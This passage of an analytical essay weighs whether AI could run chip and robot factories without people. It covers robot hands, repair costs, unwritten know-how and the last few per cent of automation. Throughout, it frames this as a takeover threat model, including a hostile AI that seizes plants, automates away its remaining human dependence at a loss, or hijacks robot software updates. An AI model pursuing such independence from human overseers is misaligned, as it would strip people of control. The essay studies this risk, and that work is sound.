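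The November forecasts should change Lee's estimate even less. He had already allowed that AI might have the necessary mental abilities within ten years, and his median was still 50 years. If those abilities arrive in two years and the later steps take as long as he expected, his median falls to 42 years. It would fall much further only if AI also sped up the physical work.

### Whether robots lack good hands or good control

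Cotra suspects that control software is the main limit on today's humanoid robots. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind, especially the hands.

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in detail that today's humanoid robots won't learn to use their hands as deftly as people do. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes a test in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

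Brooks mainly argues that humanoid makers lack data on touch. Machine learning mastered speech, images and text because people had already found good ways to record and transmit them, but nobody has developed an equivalent for touch. Humanoid makers therefore train their robots largely on video, which shows how a hand moves but leaves out most of what it feels. Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

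Binder replies that most work doesn't need a human hand. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through machines. A factory can also bolt a tool straight onto a robot arm, so the robot doesn't have to grip it.

The match test partly supports Binder, because the woman did light the match. A robot that took four times as long as a worker but ran for three shifts would produce three quarters of the worker's daily output. But the woman could still feel the rest of her hand, and someone wearing a prosthetic hook can feel the cable pull. Many robot grippers give their controllers less information than that.

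Robots have since done several tasks that seemed to need touch. In September 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, posted 15 household challenges, such as using a key and hanging up a buttoned shirt. Within months the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its robots had simple grippers and no force sensors. A camera near the fingers showed how the rubber pads and the object deformed, which let the software judge the force. Holson had thought home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. But he warns that the same robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take ten times as much data.

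A newer method needs no demonstrations. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, a study from Apple, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) let the general-purpose model Claude Opus 5.5 control a robot arm with a two-finger gripper. The model looked at camera images, wrote code to move the arm, checked the result and tried again. It succeeded in 104 of 108 trials on 12 tasks. Two leading models trained specifically for robots succeeded in 49 and 30, though the comparison was slightly unfair to them because only the general model could recover from errors in the arm's controller. When a book lay too flat to grasp, the general model first pushed it to the edge of the table. It also won a game of chess with real pieces and put them away in drawers.

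General AI progress directly improved the robot's performance. On a simulated test, the same arm and set-up succeeded 35.2% of the time with Opus 4.5, which was current at the start of 2026, and 82.8% of the time with Opus 5.5. This is good evidence for Cotra's view, at least for light work on a table.

Speed and reliability are still poor. A successful trial took 280 seconds on average, and the model spent 211 of them thinking. If it thought ten times faster, the average would fall to about 90 seconds. At the current speed, four failures in 108 trials is about one failure every two hours.

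Hands with several fingers are much harder to control. *HandsOn* (Luo, He et al., 2026) tested them in simulation on 50 tasks, including operating tools and fitting parts together. The best model trained on these tasks succeeded 29.1% of the time, while GPT-6, which had no training on them, succeeded 5.2% of the time. People wearing finger-tracking gloves had completed all 50 tasks with the same simulated hands, so the limitation was in the software rather than the hands. But a simulation can't show whether a real hand would be strong or durable enough for factory work.

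Touch sensors, which Brooks found missing, are also improving. Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026) reports that more than 20 companies showed robot hands at a Shanghai AI conference in July, and that touch sensing is becoming standard. One hand had over 300 sensing points in its palm, still far fewer than 17,000. Le Fil Robotique's *Ant Group : Robbyant publie en open source LingBot-Touch* (2026) reports that in November a subsidiary of the Chinese company Ant Group released a touch model trained on nearly 5,000 hours of real recordings. The model works with three types of sensor, so engineers have at least begun to build the shared record of touch that Brooks said was lacking.

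*Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* (Kardoudi, 2026) describes a hand that learned to split silk strands and thread a needle. Brooks would answer that hands in videos do one task well and don't generalise. Factory operators seem to share that doubt. *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinese competition is lowering prices, but makers have yet to prove the hands can do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost.

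Control now looks like the bigger obstacle for light work done in view of a camera. There is too little evidence to tell whether the same is true for heavy work, or for repairs that must be done by touch inside a cabinet.

### Cost, wear and repair

Lee also doubts whether useful robots would spread. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see delivery robots from a company called Starship, wheeled boxes that carried lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The hardware needed no breakthrough, and Starship has since grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee guesses that the company had to make them more reliable and easier to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that delivering lunch didn't earn much.

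He expects the same problem with humanoids. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. No business will want a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

Binder is more optimistic about the price. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour saves $720 a day, so it pays for itself in six weeks. If it works at half a person's speed, it takes 12 weeks.

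On these figures, the robot saves about $5,000 a week. If it is scrap after one week, the owner loses $25,000, but if a $1,000 motor and an hour of work fix it, the owner keeps most of that week's savings. The weekly breakdowns Lee describes would therefore make the robot uneconomic only if repairs were slow or expensive.

The delivery robots are also a weak guide to factories that make chips or weapons. A chip company with more orders than it can fill can afford far more technicians than a company that earns a few dollars per lunch. An AI at war might not care about profit, but it would care whether people or robots did the repairs. Suppose a million humanoids each break down once a week and each repair takes four hours. About 24,000 repairers would have to be at work at any moment, which would require about 116,000 people working normal hours. If robots could do the job, repairs would take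 up only 2.4% of the fleet's time.

Lee allows that quantity could partly make up for quality. Cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines for them, for instance with bigger knobs. But somebody would have to alter the machines first, and an AI at the start of a conflict would mostly have the machines that exist now.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

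Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of specialists know things like which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine, and much of this isn't in any book. An AI without their help would also lack this unwritten knowledge, however much it had read.

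Cotra replies that companies may already have trained AI on this know-how by then, because automating the specialists' work would be profitable. Or AI may become so good at learning that it can start with the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

Lee isn't sure that automating the remaining work in chip plants would be profitable. He supposes that the plants have already automated most of their routine work and keep people mainly for repairs, so replacing those people would save their wages but might not produce more chips. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that people often blame a shortage of trained staff for the United States' struggle to build more chip plants. If that is right, automating the staff's expertise would be worth far more than their wages. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, and suggested that the hard part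 might be moving know-how out of Taiwan.

Robots can already learn some tasks by practice. Bagherieh and colleagues gave their system a memory for notes and code from earlier attempts. On 42 simulated two-armed tasks, practice raised its success rate from 26.4% to 84.1%, with no human demonstrations. A single example may also help a lot. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 40% of real-robot trials with no example and 80% after seeing one similar task, although there were only 25 trials of each kind.

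Trial and error is much slower in a chip plant than in a robot simulation. A simulated robot can drop a cup a thousand times in an afternoon, but an advanced wafer typically takes two or three months to make. An AI could run many experiments at once and test single steps separately, but it would still get only four to six rounds a year in which one complete run could inform the next. Its mistakes would also use up wafers and wear out machines that it might not be able to replace.

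Cotra's first reply therefore matters more for the start of a conflict. An AI that had worked in the plants for years would already have much of the know-how, while one that had just seized them would have to learn it while using up its spare parts.

### The last few per cent

Lee expects firms to keep today's pairing of a specialised machine and a person, automate 95% to 99% of each job, and then expand that arrangement. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will take over the remaining work. She compares them with language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time because their training was broad.

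Even if Lee is right, production could grow enormously. The table shows what happens if every product needs some of every kind of task. It assumes that the world's 330 million factory workers do all of today's work, and it ignores limits on materials and machines.

| Share of that work automated | Output per remaining worker | Workers needed for today's output | Lasting output if everyone leaves |
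|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times today's | 330 million | none |
| 95% | 20 times | 16.5 million | none |
| 99% | 100 times | 3.3 million | none |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 330,000 | none |
| 100% | no limit from labour | none | some, perhaps most |

The last column stays at "none" because a plant that has automated 99% of its work still stops the first time a chute jams and nobody can clear it. More automation may delay that stoppage but doesn't prevent it. An economy could therefore look almost fully automated in its productivity figures while an AI would still lose nearly all its industrial capacity within weeks if people left.

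The change can be abrupt once machines can do the last tasks, even badly. Suppose robots do 99% of the work at normal speed and the remaining 1% at a tenth of it. With human help, each product took 0.99 units of robot time. Without it, each takes 0.99 + 0.10 = 1.09 units, so the same robots make only about 9% less. If the slow step has a fixed number of robots, output may fall by 90% at first, but the owner can move more robots to that step. Output without people could thus go from nothing to most of its former level in a short time. (This is within one sector. The plant still stops if its suppliers haven't reached the same point.)

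Outsiders might not notice when factories become able to run without people. Planned Obsolescence points out that nobody would bother to hand AI research over to machines that could only just manage it alone, and the same is probably true of factories. An owner would keep technicians who do the job better than the machines, so nobody would find out whether the factory could run without them.

Whether firms take the final step depends largely on how they would do it. In a hypothetical but plausible case, a plant has one job left that needs a person at all hours. Five workers at $60,000 a year cost $300,000. If automating the job takes $3 million of special engineering, the investment takes ten years to pay off, and most owners would keep the workers. If a $30,000 general-purpose robot can do the job, it pays for itself in under six weeks. Lee's prediction fits a world where automation needs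 special engineering, while Cotra's fits one where general-purpose robots can do the work.

FANUC's experience supports Lee's view so far, since the company still plans for some staff after more than two decades of automating its cabinet factory. But FANUC had to engineer a separate solution to each problem, because no general-purpose robot was good enough.

Unlike a firm, a hostile AI might have a reason to automate the last jobs even at a loss, because it would then no longer depend on people. If an AI running a company spent millions to replace five technicians, the owners would have good reason to ask why.

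### Plans that would enlarge the base

China's government wants many more capable robots. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the centre of the industrial system and directs AI research towards physical uses, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). That research could also reduce dependence on people, because control software seems to be the main obstacle to automating much light work, and China has the factories to test it in. But even if the plan succeeds, the result could be what Lee expects, with far more robots and a technician beside each group of them.

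American companies are expanding too. Figure and 1X have each opened a factory that can make about 10,000 humanoids a year, and both plan to reach 100,000 within a few years.

In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission announced a ban on imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, citing national security, as Fortune (2026) reports. The ban will probably slow the growth of the American fleet for some years, because Chinese firms make about 97% of the world's humanoids. It also limits how many robots in the United States an AI could reach by taking over a Chinese maker's software updates. It does not stop an AI that controls an American maker, and it may help American makers grow by protecting them from competition.

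Binder doubts that regulation could prevent full automation for long. If one American state banned the robots, a neighbouring state would get the factories and the profits, and countries face the same incentive. That seems right in the long run, but an import ban or a slow permit could make a large difference over the few years that matter for an AI's starting industrial base, because output of humanoid robots has been quadrupling each year.

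### Evidence that would change their minds

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch. Cotra wants graphs of how robot hands improve and how many humanoids manufacturers build. She would also ask whether anyone could make an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which usually falls as manufacturers gain experience. She would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robotics stagnated for two or three years.

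Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easily people can repair them. A rapid rise in their number would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. If robotics advanced quickly but firms bought few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people still had an essential role.

The evidence from 2026 has shifted towards Cotra's view on most of these measures. Humanoid production has grown very fast, and robot control has clearly not stagnated. The growth in production is weaker evidence than Lee's test implies, because most buyers so far want the robots for research or shows. Makers publish almost nothing about repair, which Lee considers crucial. A few figures for the average time between failures in daily factory use would settle more of this argument than another demonstration video.

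Cotra's proposed count of the people in AI's supply chain would show dependence shrinking, but it could miss the point when the last tasks stop needing people, since a plant may keep ten workers whether or not it needs them. A direct test would be for the owner to send everyone home, leave the machines running, and record how long they kept producing and what stopped them. MTU's 66 hours is one of the few published figures that come close to measuring this. Lee's 50 years would look much too long if the best plants could run for a month by 2030 and restart themselves after faults, while Cotra's ten years would look too short if those plants still stopped after a weekend, however many robots they had bought.
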